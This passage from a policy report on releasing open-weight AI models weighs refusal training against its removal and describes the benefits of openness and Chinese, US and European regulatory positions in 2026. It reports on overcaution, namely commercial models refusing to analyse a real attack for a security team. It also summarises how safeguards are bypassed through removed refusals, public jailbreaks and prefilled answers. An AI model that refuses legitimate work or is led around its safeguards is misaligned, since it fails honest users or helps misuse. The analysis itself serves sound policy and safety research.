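Once one person removes a model's refusals and uploads the altered copy, everyone else can download it without repeating the work. By March 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. Most of their makers probably had no interest in refusals, but even harmless further training can weaken a model's refusals, so a developer can't assume that the models people run refuse as much as the original.

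Critics can also argue that refusals hinder honest users. Hugging Face's security team turned to its own copy of GLM-5.2 because commercial services refused to analyse a real attack. A model that refuses less would have helped such users and made little difference to an attacker.

Defenders of refusal training point to users who aren't trying to get around it. Many people reach an open-weight model through an app that somebody else runs, where they can only type messages. They include teenagers and people in crisis who ask about suicide or self-harm. If the company running the app hasn't added a filter, the behaviour trained into the weights is their only protection. Before releasing Inkling, Thinking Machines had an outside company, Handshake AI, test it on suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety.

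There is good evidence that the refusals built into open-weight models work when nobody tries to bypass them. Even without an outside filter, Kimi K3 refused most of the unsafe prompts in Agarwal's audit and very few of the harmless ones.

The claim that refusals discourage casual misuse has weaker support. Some people may give up after one refusal, but copying a public jailbreak, such as the one that defeated DeepSeek-V4-Pro, takes no skill. Existing studies measure how often attacks succeed, not how many people try them. A useful experiment would give ordinary volunteers a mildly prohibited task and count how many stop after the first refusal, with and without easy access to an altered copy of the model.

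Refusal training is worth doing for people who use a model without modifying it, provided it doesn't block too much legitimate work. But it should count for almost nothing in the decision to publish the weights, because the developer has to assume that somebody will remove it. It is therefore a mistake for a developer to cite a good refusal rate as a reason why release is safe.

### What openness adds

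A developer deciding whether to release weights also has to count the benefits. The best documented one is safety research. To show that refusals depend heavily on the first few tokens of an answer, researchers needed models whose probabilities they could read and whose weights they could change. Nearly all the evidence in the earlier sections about templates and prefilled answers also comes from open-weight models. Closed models may have the same weaknesses, but outsiders have far fewer ways to look for them.

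Defenders also benefit from released weights. The winners of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. OpenAI turned its gpt-oss weights into gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that check text against a safety policy. A defender with its own copy can also keep sensitive data in-house. Because the developer can't take the weights back, no provider can cut off the defender's access in the middle of an emergency.

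Releasing the weights lets people test the model for bias or hidden behaviour and correct what they find. But the weights alone don't reveal what the developer trained the model on, and Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* observes that developers seldom share their training data and code.

Some of these benefits don't require a public download. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find and fix flaws, and a developer can let vetted researchers work directly with its model's weights. However, the developer then chooses who examines its model and might prefer friendly examiners. No form of hosted access can give users independence from the provider.

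A developer that measures the risks of a release against the models already available should measure the benefits the same way. If a new model adds little danger because equally strong ones are available, it probably adds little for researchers and defenders too. There are exceptions, such as a model that is much cheaper to run, or one that a hospital may use when its rules exclude the alternatives.

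### Government positions in late 2026

China matters most here because many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies. Cheung and Wang describe a growing consensus there around "tiered governance", in which companies could freely publish models with basic abilities, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay inside the country. As of August 2026, this proposal by legal scholars had begun to appear in state media but had not become law.

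Chen Bing of Nankai University presented the most detailed version at a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May. Under it, developers of basic technology would register it with the authorities. Frontier technology would be subject to export controls and a security assessment. Technology central to national security would in principle stay closed.

Chen's tiers look similar to DeepSeek's but serve a partly different purpose. DeepSeek sorts models by the harm they could do, whereas export controls also keep valuable technology away from foreign rivals, so a harmless model could still be too valuable to export. Another scholar, Huang Li, proposes a list of banned releases, including any model whose weights could help people make chemical or biological weapons or find flaws in computer systems. Taken literally, the computer-flaw ban would rule out GLM-5.2, which worked on every exploit task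 CAISI gave it, and probably most other strong models.

The Chinese government has reasons not to rush to restrict open weights. They let Chinese chipmakers adapt their hardware to leading models, spread Chinese technology abroad, and allow ministries and the army to run models offline on classified data. In his July speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi Jinping called for both openness and "security and controllability", which Webster reads as an unresolved tension. Webster expects officials to intervene only when security risks that they can't otherwise reduce outweigh the economic benefits. Officials may also feel they have time, since by common estimates China's open models trail the leading American ones by about six months. American companies should therefore encounter new dangers first, though this lag helps only if Chinese officials act before a model's weights are released.

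There are signs that the Chinese government is getting more directly involved. Cheung and Wang report that the Commerce Ministry has called in three big developers, Zhipu, Alibaba and ByteDance, for talks about restricting the strongest models, where officials also suggested that leaking or stealing AI technology could become a national security offence. Formal guidance may also come from technical standards. Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests that a safety framework drafted with help from Alibaba, Huawei and government-linked technical bodies could become a basis for later policy.

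Companies sometimes decide for themselves whether to release weights. Alibaba kept its strongest Qwen 3.6 model behind an API, which Webster thinks was probably for business reasons, then resumed publishing its largest models with Qwen 3.8. 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent have since announced measures to reduce the hacking abilities of their advanced models. These measures could still work after users download the weights, depending on how the companies implement them. A filter would not, and further training may restore even an ability that earlier training removed.

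The United States had no legal tool for controlling published weights as of August 2026, according to Cheung and Wang. A January 2025 rule would have required licences for exporting the weights of advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights, and the government withdrew it two days before it was due to take effect. By July 2026, discussion in Washington had turned to banning or labelling open-weight models by country of origin. Origin is a poor measure of a model's risk, since prefilled answers bypassed the safeguards of the American gpt-oss models just as they did those of Chinese models.

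California's SB 53 governs what developers must publish about their models but leaves them to decide whether to release the weights. European enforcement can include recalls. A recall could stop a developer from distributing a model and perhaps make large platforms take it down, but it would not remove copies from people's own machines.
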